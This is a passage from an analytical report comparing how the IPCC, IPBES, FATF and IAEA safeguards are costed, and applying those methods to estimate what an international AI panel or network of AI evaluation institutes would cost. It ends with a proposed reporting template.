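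Delivery cost is the better measure for choosing between forms of organisation, even when the estimates have wide ranges. An estimate of $18–22 million for the IPCC could easily be wrong by several million. The headline figure of $8 million is precise, but it understates the resources needed to write the reports by more than that.

### Different products

Even perfect accounts would not make the four bodies comparable, because they do different things. The IPCC and IPBES do not have to gather evidence themselves, and they do not judge whether a particular country is telling the truth. The FATF does judge countries, but mostly from documents and interviews. The IAEA measures nuclear material and looks for signs that a state has hidden some.

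The last of these needs a kind of work that the others do not. For each state it evaluates under its newest procedure, the IAEA identifies every plausible route to material for a weapon and estimates how long each would take. It puts routes of two years or less in the most urgent group, and checks short routes and sensitive materials more often. Experts from 13 governments and the European Commission helped it define a model secret plant so that staff would estimate these times consistently. By mid-2025 the agency had prepared or updated plans of this kind for 45 states. Inspectors then have to visit, take measurements, and maintain cameras and seals between visits.

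The results also last for different lengths of time. Governments can use an IPCC assessment for most of a decade. The IAEA's conclusion about a state covers only one year, so the agency has to repeat the work annually.

Correcting the budgets for missing costs would not show why they differ. If IAEA safeguards cost 11 to 17 times as much as the IPCC, the difference could come from how the IAEA employs people or from the nature of its work. There are only a few bodies to compare, and no purely voluntary panel inspects nuclear plants, so the comparison cannot separate the two explanations. It gives no reason to think that a network could do the IAEA's job for the IPCC's price.

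### Cost per country, per day and per report

An analyst might try to avoid this problem by dividing each budget by a common unit, as the table does for the FATF and IAEA safeguards. The IPCC and IPBES can't be included because they neither assess countries nor carry out inspections.

| Unit | FATF | IAEA safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Headline budget per country assessed in the year | €1.6–2.4 million | €0.86 million |
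| Headline budget per person-day on site | €17,000–37,000 | €11,300 |
| Delivery cost per working day of everyone involved | about €1,000 | €1,200–1,600 |

Per state assessed in a year, the FATF costs two to three times as much as IAEA safeguards. Nuclear Engineering International reported that the IAEA drew conclusions for 189 states in 2023, while the FATF completes six to nine evaluations a year. But the IAEA repeats its work every year, whereas the FATF's current round lasts about seven years. Seven years of safeguards cost €6 million per state, so the FATF looks cheaper over that period. Neither period is the right one for the comparison, and the ranking depends on which is chosen.

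The FATF's figure also assigns all of the secretariat's costs, including the cost of writing standards, to a handful of evaluations. Dividing the budget by the more than 200 jurisdictions that follow those standards gives about €70,000 each, which is far too low because nine regional bodies share the work of evaluating them. One of these bodies, MONEYVAL, produced the first evaluation of the new round, on Latvia, according to the Council of Europe's *FATF and MONEYVAL adopt report on Latvia*. MONEYVAL belongs to the Council of Europe, so the FATF's budget does not show what that evaluation cost.

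An average per state also describes the IAEA's work poorly. In June 2025, 99 states had special protocols because they held little or no nuclear material. For 13 of them, an older version of the protocol suspends the agency's right to carry out checks, and the IAEA said it could no longer draw a conclusion about them. Most of the money goes to a much smaller group of countries with reactors, enrichment plants or fuel factories. The average of €0.86 million is probably far too high for the 99 states and too low for Japan.

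Comparing the cost per day on site misleads for a different reason. The FATF does much of its checking at a desk before and after the visit, and the IAEA does a great deal of its own at headquarters. The IAEA is also trying to reduce the time its inspectors spend in the field. Some of its instruments now send their data to Vienna, and a robot that checks spent fuel shortens visits to storage pools. If such tools cut days in the field by 10 percent and the budget stayed the same, the cost per day would rise from €11,300 to €12,600, making the agency look less efficient when its methods had improved.

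Counting everyone's working days, wherever they spend them, avoids that problem, but the resulting figure is little more than an average day's pay plus some equipment and overheads. It reflects the already known fact that nuclear inspectors need more expensive tools than financial assessors, and does not measure how much useful checking a day produces.

The IPCC and IPBES both produce reports, so their spending can be compared per report. The IPCC's spending in 2025 and its normal plan for 2026 to 2029 total CHF 39.8 million. Divided among the seven reports that are the main products of the current cycle, that is CHF 5.7 million each, more than four times the $1.5 million reported for IPBES's assessment of biodiversity, water, food and health. But the IPCC figure includes the secretariat and meetings of governments, while the IPBES figure probably covers only spending on that one assessment.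 The IPCC's reports also range from a full review of climate physics to a manual for counting certain emissions.

### Counting too much national work

Someone who distrusts headline budgets can make the opposite mistake and count everything a network's members do as the network's cost. Adding the assessed countries' preparation, at €11–53 million a year, raises the FATF's total to €27–76 million, or two to five times its budget. Adding what banks spend on checking customers would make the total many times larger, and a critic could then describe the FATF as a small office that causes enormous waste.

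Much of this work would go on without the FATF. More than 200 jurisdictions supplied it with case studies and other information in 2024–25, and most of the cases presumably came from investigations police had already carried out. The cost the FATF adds is the time spent choosing the cases and writing them up.

The critic would have to apply the same rule to the IAEA, because counting compliance costs for only one body would reverse the original mistake. Plant operators and national authorities spend an estimated €102–383 million a year on safeguards, which would bring the total for nuclear inspections to €326–674 million, although operators would do much of that work anyway.

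Leaving out work that would have happened anyway lowers the cost of a network, but the headline figure is still too low. If half the time IPCC authors give is reading they would have done for their own research, the panel's cost falls from $18–22 million to $17–19 million, which is still more than twice what the trust fund spends.

Duplication is harder to judge. Kerry and colleagues accept that some efforts in a network will repeat others, and see this as a benefit because some will succeed where others fail. They may be right, but each repeated effort still takes staff time that a small central budget does not show. An estimate should count that time as a cost of the network and treat the value of the duplication as a separate question.

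### Comparisons that work

The most useful comparison would take one task and change only who employs the people doing it. Evaluations of FATF members come close to this. Governments lend the assessors for most of them, but the IMF or the World Bank is expected to lead about one a year with its own staff, using the same standards. If both kinds of team recorded their time on a few evaluations of countries with similar financial sectors, most of the difference in delivery cost between them would be due to staffing. A rougher comparison is possible in nuclear inspection, where ABACC borrows its inspectors from Brazilian and Argentine institutions and the European Commission employs its own. Comparing their costs for inspecting similar fuel plants would be much fairer than comparing the IPCC with the IAEA.

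Comparing a body with itself over time is also sound, as long as the count follows the people and not only the money.

The IPCC and IPBES are similar enough to compare by delivery cost, provided that the comparison counts the same items for both and values every expert's time at the same rate. On present evidence, the IPCC's delivery cost is somewhat higher, but the estimates are too rough to show which body produces a chapter more cheaply.

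Comparing headline budgets is a fair way to see what members must pay, if the figures are for actual spending and cover the same functions. Exchange rates can distort the comparison, however. The IAEA prepares its budget as if one euro were worth one dollar, so when the euro is worth more, the dollar part of its spending looks larger in euros than it is.

Other comparisons should be dropped. Comparing the IPCC's spending with the IAEA's whole budget is misleading because the first leaves out labour the IPCC doesn't pay for and the second includes unrelated programmes. Dividing the FATF's budget by 200 countries understates the cost per country because regional bodies pay for some of the work. Comparing a panel's delivery cost with an inspectorate's regular budget is no better than comparing their headline figures, since it corrects only one of the two. Comparing a body that summarises research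 with one that inspects factories cannot show that borrowed experts would do inspections more cheaply.

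## Costing an international AI body

Proposals for an international AI body rarely include a budget. *A Financial Primer on a New International AI Organization* (Curl, 2024) estimates what such a body would cost. Curl, then a law student at Harvard, listed the annual budgets of 20 international organisations, sorted them into six groups by function, and gave a cost range for an AI body in each group.

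| Function of the AI body | Estimated yearly cost ($ million) |
|---|---|
| Building scientific consensus | 5–50 |
| Coordinating policy | 50–500 |
| Enforcing standards | 50–500 |
| Managing systemic risks and crises | 100–1,000 |
| Joint research | 1,000–10,000 |
| Sharing benefits | 1,000–10,000 |

There appears to be no estimate of similar scope from 2025 or 2026. A July 2025 report by the United Nations Secretary-General covered the financing of AI capacity-building, which is closest to the last group, but that is a different question from what a panel or an inspectorate would cost.

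### What the ranges rest on

All six ranges start from headline budgets. Curl puts the IPCC at $10 million a year, which is closer to its approved budgets than to the roughly $8 million its trust fund spent in 2025. The estimated delivery cost is $18–22 million. The range for a scientific panel includes all of these figures, so correcting for unpaid work doesn't invalidate it. But the correction makes the bottom of the range, $5 million, implausible for a panel as large as the IPCC or IPBES, though a much smaller one might operate on that amount.

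Curl describes the IAEA as the most cited example of a body that enforces standards. The IAEA's whole regular budget is near the top of the range for this function, but safeguards alone cost an estimated €224–291 million, which is nearer the middle. The safeguards figure is the better starting point for costing an "IAEA for AI".

Curl also contrasts the British AI institute's budget of £100 million with the American institute's $10 million. According to the Centre for Future Generations' *The global AI safety institute network, explained*, the British figure was an initial investment and the American one was for a single year. The gap between them is therefore hard to interpret.

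Curl does recognise that the IPCC gets much of its labour free, but calls this volunteer model "less viable" for AI because AI changes faster than climate science and a panel would have to update its reports more often. An AI panel would therefore need a larger budget to pay its experts. The United Nations has since set up an AI panel that does not pay its experts, so it is now possible to test this argument.

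### The United Nations panel

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. Its 40 members serve for three years, and the panel must produce a report every year. Membership is "a non-remunerated position", according to the United Nations' *Open Call for Candidates*. In the founding resolution, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), the Assembly asked the Secretary-General to provide a secretariat "within existing resources and mandates". Much of the panel's cost therefore falls on the existing budgets of other parts of the UN.

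The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) names 21 people in the secretariat, from seven UN entities. Nine work for the UN's digital technology office, three work for the UN University, and the other nine came from bodies such as UNESCO and the International Telecommunication Union as rapporteurs. If all 21 gave between a quarter and all of their time, at the same annual rate as the UN programme officer lent to IPBES ($180,600), the secretariat would cost $0.9–3.8 million a year.

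The members held a three-day meeting in person and more than 60 meetings online in about three months. Suppose each member attended 20 to 40 of the online meetings, for two hours each, and spent the same amount of time reading and drafting. Adding five days for the in-person meeting, including travel, gives 15 to 25 working days per member, or 600 to 1,000 days in all. At the programme officer's daily cost, this time is worth $0.5–0.8 million.

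An IPCC author who runs a chapter gives about six days in a typical quarter. On these assumptions, the AI panel's members worked at two to four times that rate. Their rate may fall, but the first comprehensive report is due in 2027, according to the United Nations (2026), and another must follow every year, which supports Curl's argument.

However, more than 2,600 people applied for the 40 unpaid places, so the UN had no difficulty finding volunteers. Even if each application took only half a day, the applicants together spent more time applying than the members spent on the panel's work in those three months. But they applied before anyone knew how heavy the workload would be. Whether members stay for the full three years, and how much work they do in the third year, will be better evidence.

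The European Commission sought 60 experts for its own AI panel, on renewable two-year terms. CEPIS's *European Commission Seeks Experts for New AI Scientific Panel* reports that members receive pay as well as travel expenses. Comparing how many days members of the two groups give, and how many leave early, would be far more useful for planning than another list of budgets.

### Looking for the panel's budget

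The preliminary report acknowledges "financial and in-kind contributions" from Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, but gives no amounts. In *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) objected that readers could not tell how much each donor gave, how much of it was cash, or what conditions were attached. They were concerned about influence, but the missing amounts also prevent anyone from working out the cost.

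By March 2026, donors had committed $8.6 million to the fund that raises money for the panel, according to the Digital Cooperation Fund's *An Open, Free and Secure Digital Future for All* (2026). This total could be mistaken for the panel's budget because it is close to what the IPCC spends, but it covers several years and several programmes, including one on open-source software. It also measures commitments rather than spending. By the end of 2024, donors had contributed $7.2 million and the fund had passed $2.8 million to UN organisations, according to the UNDP Multi-Partner Trust Fund Office (2025).

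The fund also allows organisations outside the UN to join its projects if they use their own resources. Their work contributes to the results, but its cost does not appear in the fund's accounts.

The budget for the panel's predecessor, an advisory body of 39 people, shows how small a headline figure can be. The Digital Cooperation Fund's *Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence* (2023) requested $357,581 for a one-year project. Travel made up 71 percent of that, mostly for a single two-day meeting in New York. The $60,000 for personnel was for consultants to help draft a report. The UN University is listed as a partner with a requested budget of $0.

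### The Safety Report and the network of institutes

The *International AI Safety Report* reviews research on the risks of advanced AI. The UK government commissioned it after a summit in 2023, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it. Its second 2025 update lists a secretariat of 13, with eight from Britain's AI Security Institute and five from Mila, a research institute in Quebec. At $120,000 to $180,600 each, they would cost $1.6–2.3 million a year if they worked on the report full time. The report as a whole appears to have no published budget.

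The UK government says academics write its *International AI Safety Report*, but it is unclear how much of their time anyone pays for. Thirty governments, the UN, the OECD and the EU can each nominate an adviser. Many nominees presumably advise as part of an existing job. Canada's, for example, is its chief science adviser, according to the report's membership list.

Bengio also co-chairs the UN panel, and the computer scientist Bernhard Schölkopf is listed for both projects. Their reading for the two reports is a joint cost, so adding separate estimates for the projects would count some of it twice.

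National AI institutes work together through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, until recently called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. It has ten members, including the United States, Britain, Kenya and the EU. Its members met in Seoul in July 2026 and completed a first guide to good practice in testing AI, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

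The network doesn't seem to have a central budget, and no figure appears to exist for what its members spend on joint tests. Before the network first met, CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024) warned members that working together would take staff time, capacity and possibly money. It also noted that the G7, the OECD, the UN and others were competing for the same small group of officials' time.

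Members' budgets suggest which of them can spare staff time. According to Dudley-Nicholson's *AI on a budget*, Australia's institute has A$3.5 million for the current financial year and Britain's has $120 million a year. The article doesn't make clear whether the British figure is also in Australian dollars. If a joint test took A$200,000 of staff time from each institute (an invented figure), it would use nearly 6 percent of Australia's budget and less than 0.2 percent of Britain's, whether the British figure is in Australian or US dollars. As with FATF assessors, an equal contribution is a much greater burden on a small agency.

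### Computing time

Testing an AI model uses computing power, which has no real equivalent in the costs of a climate panel. The cost of a test is roughly:

computing cost = *t* × *r* × *m* × *c*

Here *t* is the number of tasks, *r* is the number of times each model attempts each task, *m* is the number of models, and *c* is the cost of one attempt. In an invented example, a test with 500 tasks, five models and ten attempts by each model at each task requires 25,000 attempts, which cost $25,000 at $1 each or $250,000 at $10 each. A short question costs much less than a task on which a model works by itself for hours, so tests of AI agents, the systems that carry out such tasks, can cost far more than tests of knowledge.

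An evaluator still needs much less computing than a developer. Curl points out that research on risks usually requires only enough computing to test and adjust existing models, not to train new ones. The Allen Institute for AI, which trains models, was spending about $30 million a year on computing when Curl wrote.

Companies can donate computing as credits for their services. The list price is the replacement cost, which is what the body would have to pay for the same computing. The company's own cost is lower, especially if the chips would have stood idle. Suppose credits with a list price of $1 million cost the company $400,000 to honour. A planner should count them at $1 million, while a study of what the donor gave up should count them at $400,000. The body should also record how much computing it used, because a change in price could otherwise look like a change in how much the company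 gave.

Free computing can also make an international body dependent on the provider. Tech Policy Press made this criticism of a proposed Global AI Fund, which might rely on technology companies for computing, models and expertise. The problem is more serious for an evaluator, which may need credits from the company whose model it is testing.

### Access to unreleased models

Britain's AI Security Institute tests leading AI systems before their developers release them. Nobody sells this early access on an open market, so it has no replacement cost in the usual sense.

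When a company gives an evaluator access to its model, the time its engineers spend setting up the access and answering questions is part of the delivery cost. If the company delays a release while it waits for the results, the lost income is a compliance cost. The value of the access to the evaluator is a benefit and belongs in neither category. Pricing the access by what a rival would pay to see the model could produce an enormous figure that wouldn't help a planner estimate what the body needs.

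Access is better described both in days and by what the evaluators could do. Ten days of typing questions into a finished product is a much smaller contribution than ten days of access to the model's internal workings and the developer's test results.

This item is likely to grow. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) reports that by September 2026 several large AI companies had committed to giving outside evaluators access to their operations. More than 100 people signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which calls for evaluators to disclose the nature of their access, have no other significant business with the company, and accept no payment that depends on the findings.

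The last condition would still allow a fixed fee. Curl suggests that an AI body could charge about 45 companies $200,000 each for audits, which would bring in $9 million a year (he rounds this to $10 million). Such fees would shift part of the cost to the companies, much as the EMA's fees do for medicines, but wouldn't reduce the work.

### Staff whom companies would pay far more

OpenAI had to publish its highest salaries when it was a nonprofit. Its 2016 tax return shows that it paid its top researcher, Ilya Sutskever, more than $1.9 million, and another, Ian Goodfellow, more than $800,000, although he had joined only in March. These were exceptional researchers, and the figures are a decade old, but the lower one is still more than four times the cost of a UN programme officer.

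For most of the donated work described so far, payroll cost and replacement cost are within a factor of two or three of each other, but they can be much further apart for AI specialists. A government might spend $120,000 a year on an evaluator whom the body could replace only by paying $400,000, half of Goodfellow's pay. Both figures are assumptions. Twenty such people would cost their governments $2.4 million a year, and replacing them would cost the body $8 million a year.

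Market pay probably overstates the replacement cost of most staff. Some people accept less to work for a government because they think the work is important or want access they couldn't get elsewhere. The Centre for Future Generations reports that within 81 days of its founding, the British institute had hired people with more than 50 years of combined experience at leading AI companies. A body that needed a few dozen specialists might do the same, but it would be harder for ten institutes and an international secretariat all recruiting at once.

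Experts employed by companies raise the opposite problem, because their payroll cost is the market price. In June 2026, the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* counted four UN panel members whose main jobs were at large American technology firms. If one of them earned $800,000, a record based on payroll would make the company look about 15 times as generous as the employer of an academic on IPBES's $52,000 who did the same work. It would be fairer to value everyone's days at one rate and record the employer separately.

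### A network with a $10 million secretariat

Suppose governments lend a new network 20 people, 100 outside experts work for it part-time, and ten national institutes run joint evaluations. Its headline budget is the $10 million a year that its secretariat spends, which covers the secretariat's own staff, meetings, travel and the secondees' allowances.

In the low, middle and high estimates, a year of work costs $120,000, $200,000 and $400,000 respectively, whoever does it. The experts contribute 10, 15 or 20 percent of a year. Each institute assigns the equivalent of three, six or ten full-time people to joint evaluations, and AI companies together provide the equivalent of two, five or ten to support them.

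The institutes run four joint evaluations a year, each with 25,000 runs, as in the example above. The low estimate assumes that the institutes divide the runs and that each run costs $1. The other estimates assume that all ten institutes repeat every run to see whether they get the same results, at $3 or $10 per run.

| $ million a year | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secretariat (headline budget) | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
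| 20 secondees | 2.4 | 4.0 | 8.0 |
| 100 part-time experts | 1.2 | 3.0 | 8.0 |
| Staff of ten national institutes | 3.6 | 12.0 | 40.0 |
| Company staff | 0.2 | 1.0 | 4.0 |
| Computing | 0.1 | 3.0 | 10.0 |
| Delivery cost | 17.5 | 33.0 | 80.0 |

The delivery cost is between $17.5 million and $80 million, roughly two to eight times the headline budget. The high estimate is unlikely because it uses the high end of every cost assumption and prices everyone as a specialist whom a company wants to hire. If a third of the people in the middle case cost $400,000 each and the rest $200,000, the total would be about $40 million.

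The next table changes one assumption at a time and leaves the others at their middle values.

| Assumption | Range | Delivery cost ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Price of a year's work | $120,000–400,000 | 25–53 |
| People at each institute | 3–10 | 27–41 |
| Computing | $0.1–10 million | 30–40 |
| Share of a year given by each expert | 10–20 percent | 32–34 |
| Company staff | 2–10 people | 32–34 |

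The cost of labour affects the total most. The unbilled work in the middle case equals 100 full-time people, so each $10,000 added to the annual cost per person adds $1 million. The number of people at the institutes has the next largest effect, and a planner could narrow that range by asking the institutes. Computing varies by a factor of 100 between the low and high estimates but still affects the total less than either.

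The experts account for only $3 million of the middle estimate. Paying them, as Curl recommends, would raise the headline budget from $10 million to $13 million and leave the delivery cost unchanged. That seems a modest price to make an annual report less dependent on unpaid evening work. It would not change the institutes' contribution, which is larger.

Curl also argues that an AI body should be able to perform its core functions if it lost all its voluntary contributions. Curl applies this test to money, but it is just as useful for donated work. This network would fail it, because if the institutes and other donors withdrew, the secretariat would still have its $10 million but almost no evaluations to coordinate.

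National institutes would run some of the evaluations anyway, since they have their own reasons to test AI models. If those evaluations account for half of the institutes' staff time and computing, the middle estimate falls from $33 million to $25.5 million. Cooperation might also save money overall, as CSIS expected, by sparing institutes from duplicating each other's research. But a planner in a region without such institutes would need the full $33 million.

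### A reporting template for the first year

These figures are hard to rebuild years later, as the EMA's time records showed. A new body could collect most of them from the start with seven lines. The last column uses the middle case.

| Line | What to record | How to price it | $ million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central spending | Actual spending, including earmarked money | The accounts | 10.0 |
| Lent staff | Post, lender and months served | One standard yearly rate | 4.0 |
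| Outside experts | Days worked, type of employer, who paid | The same rate, per day | 3.0 |
| Joint evaluations | Days worked at each institute | The same rate, per day | 12.0 |
| Computing | Amount used and who supplied it | Public list price | 3.0 |
| Model access | Developer, days, type of access and company staff days | Staff days only | 1.0 |
| Unpriced items | Free rooms, travel that employers pay for, anything else | A list without values | – |

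Each person should appear on only one line, with a note of who pays. The body should publish the standard rate so that readers can substitute their own, and should keep it fixed for several years, apart from adjustments for inflation. It should also give the largest donor's share of each line, because a total of, say, $3 million for computing doesn't show whether one company supplied nearly all of it.

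The UN panel is already expected to do part of this, because the resolution that created it says that voluntary contributions should be public "in the interest of full transparency". Listing the donors' names without amounts satisfies that only on a very narrow reading.

Using the template would cost roughly $260,000 a year in the middle case, less than 1 percent of the delivery cost, though contributors could object that it wastes their time. Sixty people at the institutes and 100 experts would have to log their hours. At five minutes for each day worked, this would take about 1,400 hours a year, worth roughly $160,000. Half a post in the secretariat to compile the results would add $100,000. Keeping logs for only three months of the year would cut the cost of logging by three-quarters. Secondees need no time sheets, because a record of the months they served is enough.

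A more serious objection is that reporting would drive contributors away. An institute that works with intelligence agencies may not want to reveal how many people it has working on a subject. A small country may fear that its contribution will look stingy beside Britain's, and a large country may fear that this year's figure will become next year's minimum. Companies may refuse to confirm that an unreleased model exists.

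The body could meet most of these concerns by publishing the institutes' days as a single total and waiting until a model is on sale before naming it. Standard rates would also keep salaries private. However, a combined total would hide which governments are doing the work. The body should name each donor and the amount for cash and computing, where the risk of influence is greatest.

Some contributors would still refuse. The secretariat could estimate an institute's missing days from the days other institutes report, and mark the figure as an estimate. It has less room to bargain with an AI company, because no one else can offer access to that company's models. The body should not turn down this access because the company won't count its engineers' hours, but it also should not agree to hide which company provided it.
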